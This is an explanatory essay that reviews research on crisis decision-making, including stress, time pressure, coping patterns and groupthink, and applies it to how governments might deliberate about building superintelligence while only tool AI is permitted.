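# Decision Quality Under Threat and Time Pressure: What Crisis Research Predicts for Deliberation About Superintelligence

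## What counts as a crisis and what counts as a good decision

Crisis researchers study how people make decisions when they believe that something important is at stake and that time is short. Political scientists have worked mainly on diplomatic confrontations, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Psychologists have studied stress in the laboratory, and organisation researchers have looked at companies and agencies in trouble. Their findings may be relevant to deciding whether and how to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work.

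Suppose governments agree to allow only tool AI, which is AI restricted to narrow or non-autonomous uses under human direction, such as a program that proposes drug molecules for chemists to test. The agreement gives people time to decide about superintelligence, but it does nothing about nuclear missiles, and a group with the right skills can still make a dangerous pathogen. AI also remains a danger, because people can misuse tools and a state or company can secretly break the agreement. Will people who deliberate under these conditions decide well?

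According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord wants humanity to reach existential security before it begins what he calls the Long Reflection. Existential security is a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. *What is existential security?* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. The Long Reflection is a period in which humanity would work out its values and long-term choices before taking irreversible steps. Ord proposed it with the philosopher William MacAskill, and *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* puts its length at anywhere from centuries to millions of years.

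Simple arithmetic supports Ord's order. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. If the total risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a chance of (5/6)³, or about 58%, of surviving three centuries of reflection. But security may not come first. In the tool-AI scenario, people start to deliberate while the dangers are still present, so the quality of their deliberation depends partly on how danger affects them.

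### Definitions of crisis

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals of the people deciding, leaves them only a short time to respond, and takes them by surprise. He wanted a definition narrower than everyday usage, which covers almost any urgent problem, so that cases could be compared.

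Hermann treated threat, time and surprise as three scales. Set at right angles they form a cube, and the eight corners of the cube are eight ideal types of situation. Threat is low at four of the corners, where he expected governments to follow routine, leave the matter to middle-level officials or drift. The other four corners combine high threat with different amounts of time and warning:

| Type | Time | Anticipated? | Example | Expected way of deciding |
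|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Short | No | US decision to defend South Korea, 1950 | A few top officials decide on little new information and lean on past cases |
| Reflexive | Short | Yes | Berlin blockade, 1948 | Officials carry out an earlier plan with small changes |
| Innovative | Long | No | Britain's notice that it would end aid to Greece, 1947 | Able people search widely and new ideas get a hearing |
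| Deliberative | Long | Yes | Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 | Many agencies take part and bargain hard over rival proposals |

The last column lists hypotheses, as Hermann acknowledged. He also treated "short" as a matter of degree. President Truman first met his advisers about Korea on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early that Friday, whereas a ballistic missile already in flight would leave far less time.

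A missile alert therefore combines extreme threat with very little time to decide. It is less clearly a surprise. The alert may come on a quiet day, but nuclear states have planned for one for decades, and Hermann counted contingency planning as a sign that an event is not wholly a surprise. An alert thus falls somewhere between the crisis and reflexive corners, where leaders may simply carry out their existing plan.

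An epidemic's position in the cube changes over time. Health officials expect epidemics, but they are usually surprised by the particular pathogen and the month it arrives, and they may have only days or weeks to contain the first outbreak. At that stage all three scores are high. A year later the threat may be just as grave, but the epidemic is no longer a surprise and governments have months to choose among vaccines and restrictions.

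In an AI race, companies or states compete to build the most capable systems first. People who think superintelligence could end in catastrophe will rate the threat very high, but they have also seen the race coming for years and have months or years to decide. Under Hermann's definition, the race therefore belongs at the deliberative corner and is not a crisis, unless an event in the race, such as the discovery that a rival is about to finish, suddenly shortens the time to decide.

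Michael Brecher's revised definition makes it harder to decide whether the AI race is a crisis. Brecher, also a political scientist, published it in *State Behavior in International Crisis* (1979), reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). He dropped surprise and replaced "short" time with "finite" time. Leaders must know that they cannot put off a response indefinitely, even if the deadline is vague and months away. He widened the threat from high-priority goals to basic values, which must include at least one core value such as the survival of the population. He allowed a crisis to start from events inside a country as well as outside it. He also required that leaders see a high probability of military hostilities. He suggested a working threshold of at least one half, although he thought that a jump from 10% to 30% could matter as much to leaders.

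The change affects how the Berlin confrontation of 1961 is classified. It lasted three months, and American leaders had expected it. Hermann classified it as a deliberative situation, but Brecher counted it as a crisis and cited it as proof that a crisis needs neither surprise nor a short deadline. Hermann's own simulations gave Brecher some support, since threat and short time tended to go together in them while surprise had no significant relation to either. *Crises in World Politics* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1982) records that Hermann later gave up surprise as a necessary condition.

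Brecher also distinguished crisis time from clock time. Leaders who have 48 hours to settle a problem that takes 24 will feel little time pressure, but they will feel a lot if it takes 96. Time pressure in this sense is the belief that they must decide before they can properly search for and weigh options. If the question is hard enough, leaders can feel this pressure even with months to decide. Few questions are harder than whether to build superintelligence, so even a deadline several years away could create it.

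The condition about war excludes nearly every epidemic, and an AI race meets it only if leaders come to expect fighting over the race. Brecher and Wilkenfeld restricted their research to military-security crises and acknowledged that there are others. Organisation researchers do not require the condition. In an article in Boin's collection, Christine Pearson and Judith Clair describe an organisational crisis as an unlikely event with unclear causes and remedies that threatens an organisation's viability and that people believe calls for swift decisions. Shapiro and Gilbert (1975), in *Crisis Management*, a review of more than 100 studies for the US Defense Department, also list uncertainty alongside threat, time pressure and surprise. The common core of these definitions is a situation that decision-makers see as a serious threat to basic goals, with little time to respond.

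### From situation to choice

In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the political scientist Alexander George (1986) described how a threat could make someone decide worse, through a causal chain with six links: situation, perceived threat, anxiety, coping pattern, information processing and choice. A leader judges that a situation endangers something he or she values, and that judgment arouses anxiety or fear. The leader then copes with the feeling, for instance through careful search, avoidance or panic. The coping pattern affects how the leader looks for information, compares the options and picks one.

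In this account, anxiety affects decisions only indirectly, so two equally frightened leaders can decide very differently. Coping also takes time. George relates that when China entered the Korean War, Truman's first impulse was to blame his Republican opponents at home, and he turned to the problem only afterwards. George thought a defensive first reaction like this can be useful because it lets a person recover before dealing with the problem. A sudden crisis that demands an immediate answer may leave no time for that recovery.

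Threat appears at the second link of the chain, as the leader's judgment. George was explicit that threat is not an attribute of the situation, and he warned that speaking of "a stressful situation" confuses an event with its effect on a person. The same event can frighten one government and leave another calm, depending on what each values and expects to follow. Data on international crises support this view. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Using an earlier version that ended in 1994, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 one-sided crises, in which a state believed it was in crisis because of something its adversary had said or done, but the adversary saw no crisis. Because one government had acted and the other was the target, this is not a clean test of how different minds judge the same event. It does show that an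 observer cannot infer from the event alone whether a government believes it is in crisis.

Appraisals vary in accuracy. Hermann agreed that leaders act on their own reading of a situation, but he held that situations also differ measurably in how far they obstruct a government's goals. Leaders can therefore face a large danger without feeling threatened. If an engineer expects superintelligence to cure diseases and an official expects it to escape control, George's chain predicts anxiety only in the official. Even if Ord's estimate of one in ten is right, it doesn't measure how many of the people in charge feel threatened. If few of them do, they are more likely to neglect the danger than to panic.

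### Process and outcome

Process quality is how well people made a decision (which options they surveyed, which risks they examined, what information they sought), judged apart from the result. The National Academies' guide for decision-makers, *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), treats the common habit of judging a decision by its result as an error, called outcome bias, and gives an example from poker. The right play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%. A player who calls that play a mistake each time it loses, which is 49 times in 100, will wrongly learn to avoid it.

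Poker players can judge a method by their winnings over many hands. Humanity may decide about superintelligence only once, so it would have no series of similar decisions from which to learn whether its method was sound, and after an irreversible failure it could not use the lesson. The decision process is therefore the main thing anyone can check in time.

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann drew up a checklist for this purpose in 1977. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, reproduce its seven symptoms of defective decision-making. In plain words, with a council that must decide about superintelligence as the illustration, they are:

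1. Incomplete survey of alternatives. The group discusses only a few options. The council debates a permanent ban and full permission, and nobody raises a ban that expires after ten years.
2. Incomplete survey of objectives. The group loses sight of some of what it wants to achieve or protect. The council talks about safety and forgets who will hold power afterwards.
3. Failure to re-examine the preferred choice. Once a favourite emerges, members stop looking for its risks and drawbacks, even when new information about them arrives.
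4. Failure to re-examine rejected alternatives. An option that the group dismissed early stays dismissed, although the reason for dismissing it may have gone.
5. Poor information search. Members make little effort to find out what they do not know, or to consult experts who could tell them.
6. Selective bias in processing information. Members take in the facts that suit the favourite and pass over the rest.
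7. Failure to develop contingency plans. The group is so sure of success that it prepares nothing for the case where a safeguard fails or a signatory cheats.

The list is useful because a historian can apply it to minutes and memoirs without knowing how the crisis turned out. Whether groups with fewer symptoms also get better results is a separate empirical question. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined it in 19 crises, and *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) examined it in 31 cases.

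A high count of symptoms does not establish their cause. George pointed out that stress is only one of several sources of a bad decision process, and that rivalry between government departments can produce the same failures. Aldag and Fuller also object that Janis's approach treats decision quality as a group's main purpose and leaves out other results, such as whether members will stand by the decision afterwards. That omission would matter a good deal for an agreement on superintelligence, because even a well-reasoned policy would fail if half the signatories abandoned it. The National Academies' four criteria for a good decision partly address this. The decision should fit the facts, fit the values of those on whose behalf it is made, be practical (which includes being acceptable to the people affected), and be open to change when new information arrives.

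### Acute and lasting threat

An acute threat peaks within minutes, days or weeks, while a lasting threat continues for months or years. The same source can produce both. A nuclear arsenal is a lasting threat to the people within its range, and a warning of incoming missiles is an acute one. An AI race could be a lasting threat for years, then become acute in the week when one competitor seems about to win.

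An acute crisis and a long deliberation may affect people differently. George named four features that make crises stressful. Three are typical of acute threat: sudden danger to the nation and to the leader's own standing, surprise, and the need for a quick decision. The fourth is accumulated strain and fatigue, which worsens the longer a confrontation goes on. People deliberating for several years might avoid the surprise and the time pressure but still become fatigued.

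Most of the evidence concerns acute threat. Laboratory tasks typically last minutes, and the best-studied diplomatic crises lasted days or weeks. Even the unusually long Berlin crisis of 1961 took only three months. Findings from such cases may not carry over to a decision that takes years, though a long deliberation may still end quickly. In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, three or four years earlier than the American government had expected. Officials responded with NSC-68, a comprehensive strategy that called for large increases in military spending, and the Truman administration argued over it through the spring of 1950. Hermann used the episode as an example of a deliberative decision, with high threat, ample time and many parties to the debate, but it was North Korea's attack on South Korea in June that settled the argument.

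## What threat and time pressure do to individual judgment

Irving Janis and Leon Mann tried to explain why some frightened people search carefully and others panic. In *Decision Making* (1977), they argued that a hard decision is stressful because every option, including doing nothing, may bring a serious loss. In their model, people who learn of a danger ask four questions in order, and the first "no" determines how they cope.

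| Question | Coping pattern if the answer is no | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Are there serious risks if I carry on as before? | Unconflicted adherence | Carries on and disregards the warning |
| Are there serious risks if I change course? | Unconflicted change | Takes the most obvious new course without examining it |
| Can I realistically hope to find a better option? | Defensive avoidance | Puts the problem off, passes it to someone else or talks up the least bad option |
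| Is there enough time to look for one? | Hypervigilance | Searches frantically and seizes on whatever promises quick relief |

Someone who answers yes to all four questions becomes vigilant, which means searching widely and weighing the options evenly before choosing. Janis and Mann thought vigilance usually produces the best decisions when much is at stake, although the two unconflicted patterns save effort on small matters.

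Suppose a minister whose country allows only tool AI hears that a rival is secretly training a much stronger system. If she thinks the report is harmless, she keeps the policy. If the report alarms her but she sees no danger in lifting the restrictions, she lifts them. If both courses look dangerous and she can't imagine a third, such as joint inspections, she is likely to avoid the problem. If she thinks a third course may exist but expects the rival to finish within days, she may panic. She will search properly for a better course only if she thinks one may exist and that she has time to find it.

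George describes two forms of defensive avoidance that depend on the deadline. A leader with no deadline in sight can procrastinate. He tells himself that nothing has to be settled yet and stops thinking about the problem, gathering information, and planning for contingencies. A leader who has to decide soon can't do this, so he may resort to bolstering, which means exaggerating the merits of one option and the faults of the others until the choice feels easy. Bolstering often leads people to decide sooner than they need to, because deciding ends the discomfort. Subordinates who flatter the leader or are under the same stress make bolstering worse.

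The model therefore predicts different failures for short and long decisions. Leaders panic only if they believe time is running out. When a decision stretches over several years, leaders who see no good option are more likely to procrastinate. Leaders who don't feel threatened stop at the first of the model's four questions. But the model is hard to test on historical cases, because leaders seldom record how they would have answered the questions, and a historian who infers the answers from their behaviour can't then use them to explain that behaviour.

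### Effects of acute stress on thinking

George also listed the ways in which acute stress can damage complex thinking:

- **Attention and perception.** People miss important features of the situation and overlook conflicts between their own values. They consider fewer options, and they favour solutions that worked before, whether or not these suit the present case.
- **Rigidity.** They improvise less, rely more on stereotypes and resist information that challenges their beliefs. Because they tolerate ambiguity poorly, they stop searching and decide too early.
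- **Perspective.** They pay less attention to side-effects and to the long term.
- **Responsibility.** They believe that they have almost no choices left, but that their opponent could still prevent the disaster.

George took his evidence for the fourth and least obvious effect from the political scientist Ole Holsti's research on the outbreak of the First World War. As stress rose in the summer of 1914, European statesmen saw fewer and fewer alternatives for themselves and their allies but thought their adversaries were relatively free to act, so they felt less responsible for what might follow. Two governments in an AI race could reason the same way, each convinced that only the other could stop.

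According to the inverted-U hypothesis, performance improves as stress rises from a low to a moderate level, then declines as stress rises further. George accepted the curve as a general finding but thought it had little practical value. Its shape differs from person to person, and the point at which stress becomes harmful to the same person varies between tasks and can shift between occasions on the same task. That point also depends on whether the person works in a group, and on how the group is organised and led.

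These reservations make the hypothesis hard to refute. Researchers can explain a leader's good performance in a crisis by saying that the stress was moderate, and bad performance by saying that it was excessive. Ruling this out would require measuring stress separately from performance, but George noted that the historical studies of crises had no direct measure of how much stress each policymaker felt.

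### Time pressure

Time pressure can change decisions even when nobody is afraid. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people choosing among options with several attributes adapt to time pressure in stages. Suppose someone is choosing among five flats that differ in rent, size, noise and distance from work. With slightly less time than she would like, she reads the same details faster. With less still, she skips the details that matter least to her. Under severe pressure, she stops judging each flat as a whole and compares all five on rent alone.

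Simplifying in this way can be sensible. In Payne, Bettman and Johnson's computer simulations, a thorough method that ran out of time often did worse than a simple rule that had time to finish. Someone choosing among five flats who runs out of time after fully evaluating two knows nothing about the other three. The simple rule is dangerous when it leaves out a decisive attribute.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options, expresses the trade-off between speed and accuracy mathematically. In the model, a person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly up and down, but on average it drifts towards the correct answer at a rate v. The amount of random noise is s. The person answers when the evidence reaches one of two bounds, +a for the correct answer or −a for the wrong one. With the starting point midway between the bounds:

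accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

If v = 0.5, s = 1 and the bounds are at 2 and −2, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 3.05 units of time on average. Under time pressure, the person might settle for less evidence by moving the bounds to 1 and −1. The average time then falls by about 70%, to 0.92, but accuracy falls to 73%, so errors more than double.

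Harder questions have a lower drift, because each moment of thought yields less useful evidence. If v is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the person needs bounds at 10 and −10 to be right 88% of the time, and takes 76 units of time on average. When evidence builds up at a fifth of the rate, a question therefore takes 25 times as long to answer with the same accuracy. A hard question can need far more time than a deadline suited to an easy one allows.

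This arithmetic applies to simple choices, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right, but not to policymaking. A government deciding about superintelligence has to invent its options as well as choose between them, its evidence arrives at an uneven rate, and it may never learn which answer was right.

### Stress and a deadline together

In the drift-diffusion model, decisions can also get worse in two ways. Lowering the bounds makes a person faster but less accurate, while a fall in drift, perhaps because fear interferes with thinking, makes them both slower and less accurate. With the bounds at 2 and −2, a fall in drift v from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the average time from 3.05 to 3.32 and cuts accuracy from 88% to 83%.

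An experiment published in 2025 looks more like the second case. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski gave 42 people, mostly university students, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight items with different weights and values, and participants had to say whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Eight items can form 256 combinations, and participants had at most 40 seconds to think.

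Each participant attended two sessions. In one, they took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard way to cause stress in the laboratory. They gave a speech to persuade a panel to hire them for their dream job, then counted down from 2,047 in steps of 17, while two supposed experts watched. In the other, they talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15 with nobody watching. The researchers measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, and focused on the 27 people whose levels clearly rose.

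In this group, each one-standard-deviation rise in cortisol was associated with a drop of 1.7 percentage points in accuracy, from an average of about 80%, and a rise of 1.7 points in the chance of using all 40 seconds. On puzzles that people finished early, higher cortisol had no significant effect on speed, so stress didn't make them rush.

The loss was largest where stress and time pressure coincided. On puzzles where people ran out of time, the same rise in cortisol went with a fall of 4.5 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points on the others. Doroc and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and they had not preregistered the study. They also gave everyone the same time limit on every puzzle, so running out of time may partly have been a sign that someone was already struggling. An experiment that varied the deadline at random would better test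 whether time pressure makes stress more harmful.

### What the pooled experiments show

Single experiments on stress often disagree, so meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more informative. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) covers the mental abilities that support planning and self-control. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) covers gambles and similar tasks. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) covers choices between money now and more money later. The table gives their average results in standard deviations.

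| Outcome | Studies | Average effect of acute stress | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory (holding and updating information) | 34 | 0.20 worse | Shields and colleagues |
| Cognitive flexibility (switching between rules) | 6 | 0.30 worse | Shields and colleagues |
| Response inhibition (stopping a habitual action) | 6 | 0.30 better, but disputed | Shields and colleagues |
| Cognitive inhibition (ignoring distractions) | 16 | 0.21 worse, but disputed | Shields and colleagues |
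| Decisions under uncertainty | 32 | 0.17 riskier or less advantageous | Starcke and Brand |
| Preference for sooner, smaller payments | 11 | 0.18 stronger, not significant | Forbes and colleagues |

These effects are small. A loss of 0.20 standard deviations would put the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of an unstressed group, instead of the 50th. But the average may understate the harm to difficult thinking. Shields and colleagues found a loss of 0.30 on tasks that made heavy demands on working memory, compared with 0.05 on tasks that didn't, a loss that could have been chance. More severe stressors also impaired working memory more. The team's statistical model gave a loss of 0.52, or roughly the 30th percentile, for demanding tasks in the most carefully controlled studies.

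The cognitive flexibility result is closest to George's claim about rigidity. A typical test asks people to sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and a rigid person keeps using the old one. But the estimate comes from only 280 participants, and a newer experiment by Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, did not reproduce it. They tested 86 male undergraduates before and after either a stressful group task or a calm one. Stress had no significant effect on switching between rules, on either kind of inhibition or on how well pairs of students cooperated. The calm group did get better at a working-memory task with practice, while the stressed group did not.

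The two results for inhibition depend on how one classifies the tasks. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary that shares the original's title, pointed out that Shields and colleagues had counted some tests of memory and reaction time as tests of cognitive inhibition. They had also put two nearly identical tasks, both of which require people to hold back a key press, into different categories. When Dang reclassified the tasks, the improvement in response inhibition shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original categories on the grounds that they were based on earlier research. The dispute does not affect the findings on working memory and flexibility.

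Cortisol alone doesn't explain the effects. Shields and colleagues found no link between how much a stressor raised cortisol and how much it impaired working memory. In earlier experiments, doses of cortisol had not impaired these abilities overall, even though they raise cortisol levels far more than a laboratory stressor does. This is a reason for some caution about the puzzle experiment, which used cortisol as its main measure of stress.

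#### Risk

Starcke and Brand's average combines two kinds of task. Stress made decisions worse by 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy, but had an effect close to zero in the others. Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues (2017) describe two explanations in *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*. Stress may make immediate and large rewards more attractive by changing the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, so that people give less weight to possible losses. Or it may weaken control over thinking, so that people choose unsystematically before they have considered every option.

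Neither explanation justifies predicting that a frightened leader will gamble. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* describes experiments in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer, others in which it made men more cautious, and several with no difference between the sexes. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, participants were less likely after stress to choose a lottery with a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning over a certain win. This may be because the certain win required less thought. If stress pushes people towards the easiest choice, it could make them cautious in one situation and reckless in another.

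#### Short-term thinking

George's claim that stress shortens people's perspective suggests that stressed people should prefer money sooner. Psychologists measure this preference with the formula SV = A/(1 + kD), where A is an amount of money, D is the delay before it arrives, SV is what that amount is worth to the person now, and k is the person's impatience. With D in months, someone with k = 1 values €40 in a month at €20 today, while a more patient person with k = 0.5 values it at about €27.

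An earlier meta-analysis found a clear link between stress and impatience, but it included surveys that asked people how stressful their lives were. People with stressful lives often have low incomes, and so may need money sooner. Forbes and colleagues included only experiments that caused acute stress and had an unstressed comparison. They found 11, with 14 effects and 1,097 participants. The average effect was a slight shift towards impatience, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 standard deviations towards impatience to 0.20 towards patience. The results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. Without one outlying study, the average was almost exactly zero.

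This is evidence against a general rule that acute stress makes people short-sighted. It is less informative about policy, because the longest delays in these experiments were about a year and the stress was unrelated to the choice. Forbes and colleagues thought stress might matter more when it came from the same source as the decision, but they found no studies that tested this.

### When the threat is part of the problem

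In most of these experiments, researchers frighten or embarrass people and then give them an unrelated task, whereas a leader in a crisis usually has to make a decision about the threat itself. First responders and soldiers whom the psychologist Aaron Laycock and a colleague interviewed about dangerous work treated danger as part of the decision, and not only as a distraction to ignore.

For the experiments in his doctoral thesis, *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, Laycock (2025) therefore built a virtual world in which the threat was directly connected to the choices. He had published the first experiment with Guy Schofield and Cade McCall in 2024. Participants had to learn from experience which choices worked best. Under threat, they took longer to improve and scored lower in the final trials, as George's list would suggest.

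Laycock fitted a mathematical model to the participants' choices and found that people under threat were less likely to repeat a choice regardless of its results and responded more to short-term rewards. Inflexibility therefore does not explain why they did worse. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of threat rigidity, the hypothesis that threat makes people and organisations restrict information, centralise control and fall back on familiar responses.

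A second experiment helps explain how responding more to rewards could be harmful. Participants chose between options whose payoffs varied at random and sometimes changed permanently. Models of such tasks typically have two parameters. The learning rate is how far a person moves an expectation toward each new result. If someone expects a payoff of 0.5 and receives 1, the new expectation is 0.6 with a learning rate of 0.2, and 0.8 with a rate of 0.6. The inverse temperature is how consistently the person picks the option that currently looks best. If one option's expected payoff is 0.2 higher than another's, the standard formula predicts that a person with an inverse temperature of 2 picks it about 60% of the time, compared with about 88% for an inverse temperature of 10.

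Laycock found that under threat, people revised their beliefs more after each result (a higher learning rate) and then acted more firmly on those beliefs. A high learning rate helps people notice quickly when the world has really changed, but it also leads them to drop a good option after a result that was only bad luck. A government that behaved like this in an AI race might respond quickly to a real breakthrough by a rival, but it might also abandon a sound policy because of a false rumour.

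The experiments don't refute every claim about rigidity. Laycock's tasks did not ask anyone to invent a new option, and someone who switches quickly between two familiar options may still fail to think of a third. The finding about short-term reward isn't settled either. Forbes and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants also had to learn the consequences of their choices, and stress made them choose the long-term reward more often.

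### From students to leaders

The participants in these studies were much younger than most heads of government, with average ages from about 19 to 28 in the experiments that Forbes and colleagues pooled. The age difference may matter a good deal, because laboratory studies of older adults have not found that acute stress reliably impairs their working memory. Leaders also have more practice. George observed that most people who reach high office have already learned to cope with the stress of difficult decisions, and that few break down. But he added that an emotionally stable leader may still decide badly, because ways of staying calm, such as denying a danger, can harm the people who depend on the decision.

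Even some experienced leaders have broken down in crises. George mentions that Stalin apparently became depressed for a time after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and that the British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. Small average effects in the laboratory don't rule out such cases, since researchers can't ethically frighten people as much as an invasion does. Colleagues can step in when a leader visibly collapses, but subtler damage, such as failing to consider an option, is harder for them to notice.

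Laboratory experiments also leave out most of what surrounds a leader. Participants typically work alone on a problem that someone else has defined, whereas a president has advisers and departments that can correct a mistake or add to it. Laycock came somewhat closer to real conditions by studying military personnel in training. He found that people who worried about others judging them were less motivated to engage with complex problems, and that training designed to help them learn rather than to grade them could reduce this risk. Political leaders face this judgment constantly, but being less willing to tackle a complex problem does not necessarily mean being less able to solve it.

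The difference in duration is harder to bridge. Cortisol typically stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after a stressor ends, though stress hormones can affect the brain for hours. Experiments on acute stress therefore apply most directly to the hours after an alarming report, when a leader may find it harder to keep several considerations in mind or may overreact to the latest news. Years of deliberation about superintelligence would probably include a number of days with such reports. On most of those days, the leader could wait until the next morning to decide, unless an earlier plan or a rival's deadline required an immediate answer.

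## Groupthink and how it fared when tested

Advisers can catch a stressed leader's mistakes, but Irving Janis thought that advisers under strain might make the same mistakes. He used the term groupthink for what happens when a group strives for agreement at the expense of critical appraisal. He and Leon Mann saw it as a collective form of defensive avoidance, in which members reassure one another that a doubtful choice is sound.

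Janis's *Groupthink* begins with the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy approved in 1961. Kennedy asked afterwards, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis ruled out stupidity, because Kennedy's advisers were among the ablest people ever to serve an American government, and looked for the cause in how they behaved as a group.

### Janis's model

The model is a causal chain with five links: antecedents, concurrence-seeking, symptoms, a defective decision process and likely failure. Aldag and Fuller describe three kinds of antecedent. One is cohesion, roughly how much members like each other or value belonging to the group. Janis considered at least moderate cohesion necessary for groupthink, but not enough to cause it.

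The second kind is structural faults in how the group is organised and led. The group may be cut off from outside advice, its leader may push a favoured option, it may lack a methodical way of comparing options, or its members may have similar backgrounds and beliefs. The third kind is a provocative situation, in which members face a serious outside threat and have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. They may also doubt themselves because they recently failed, the task is very hard or every option seems morally wrong.

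Janis's first book on groupthink, published in 1972, did not list stress among the conditions that lead to it. According to Esser's (1998) review of the research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis added high stress from external threats in the 1982 edition, after studying the Watergate cover-up. But stress was already part of his explanation in 1972, when he suggested that groups suppress criticism to relieve the stress of deciding.

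The antecedents lead members to seek agreement. Janis named eight symptoms that could help an observer recognise this, and the table illustrates them with an imaginary committee about to approve a superintelligence project.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Members assume the project can't go badly wrong because their earlier ones succeeded |
| Belief in the group's morality | They take it for granted that the project is right because they mean well |
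| Collective rationalisation | They explain away each warning from the safety tests |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | They dismiss critics as ignorant and rivals as reckless |
| Pressure on dissenters | They call a member who objects disloyal |
| Self-censorship | Another member has doubts but keeps quiet |
| Illusion of unanimity | The others take this silence for agreement |
| Self-appointed mindguards | Someone keeps a troubling report from reaching the chair |

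A group with these symptoms tends to show the seven defects on Janis and Mann's checklist, such as surveying few options and making no contingency plans. According to the model, these defects make failure likely but not certain.

Janis built the model from four American failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs, and the escalation of the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1967. He contrasted them with two decisions he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added Watergate as a fifth failure and considered it the best example. Because he had derived the antecedents and symptoms from these cases, finding them in the same cases could not confirm the theory. Other researchers had to check whether the supposed causes distinguished the bad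 decisions from the good ones.

### Tests on historical decisions

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared public statements by leaders in three of the groupthink cases (North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) with statements from the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis. If Janis was right, leaders in the groupthink cases should have described the issues more simply, praised their own side more and disparaged their opponents more. Esser reports that Tetlock found the first two differences but not the third. Tetlock suggested that public statements might not reveal what leaders thought of their opponents. The same doubt applies to the two results that supported Janis, since leaders speak publicly to persuade and may sound simpler and more confident than they were in private.

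In 1989, Clark McCauley tested the antecedents by using Janis's own accounts to record which of eight were present in each decision. He treated the missile crisis as two decisions, which gave him six cases of groupthink and two of sound decision-making. As Aldag and Fuller point out, cohesion and external threat were high in all eight cases, so neither could explain why some groups decided badly and others well.

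The other six antecedents only weakly distinguished the groupthink decisions from the sound ones. They were present in 21 of 36 instances (58%) in the groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 (42%) in the sound ones. Watergate contributed six of the 21, and without it the share for the groupthink decisions falls to 50%. McCauley concluded that the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and similarity among members. All three are structural factors, meaning they concern how a group is organised and led.

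McCauley's result shows that a close-knit group can decide well under threat, so cohesion and threat together do not inevitably cause groupthink. His sample contained no relaxed or loosely knit groups, so it can't show what would have happened without threat or cohesion.

#### The Q-sort study

In 1992 Tetlock, Randall Peterson and three colleagues studied ten decisions: Janis's original seven and three others he had suggested might involve groupthink. They used a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a standard set of statements into piles, from least to most characteristic of a case. Each pile must contain a fixed number of statements, so a rater can't describe everything as typical. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) describes a version with 100 statements. Researchers can use it to compare groups even if different observers have described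 them from different kinds of sources.

A small example with five invented statements shows how the comparison works. The first column gives the scores for a perfect case of groupthink, and the second gives the scores for one historian's account of a real meeting.

| Statement | Ideal groupthink | Historian's account |
|---|---|---|
| Members keep their doubts to themselves | 2 | 1 |
| The leader states a preference early | 1 | 2 |
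| The group meets often | 0 | 0 |
| Members consult outside experts | −1 | −2 |
| Members return to options they rejected | −2 | −1 |

Because both columns contain the same five scores, with an average of zero, their correlation is:

r = 1 − Σd² / (2Σx²)

Here d is the difference between the two scores for a statement and x is a score in either column. The squared differences add up to 4 and the squared scores to 10, so r = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, which means the account is close to the groupthink pattern. An account that ranked the statements in reverse order would score −1.

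In the real study, the team sorted the statements from the viewpoint of those who had written about each decision, then compared the results with ideal patterns of groupthink, other bad processes and vigilant decision-making. The comparison confirmed Janis's classification of his original seven cases. On the same basis, the team classified the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not the American attempts to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* or the hostages in Iran.

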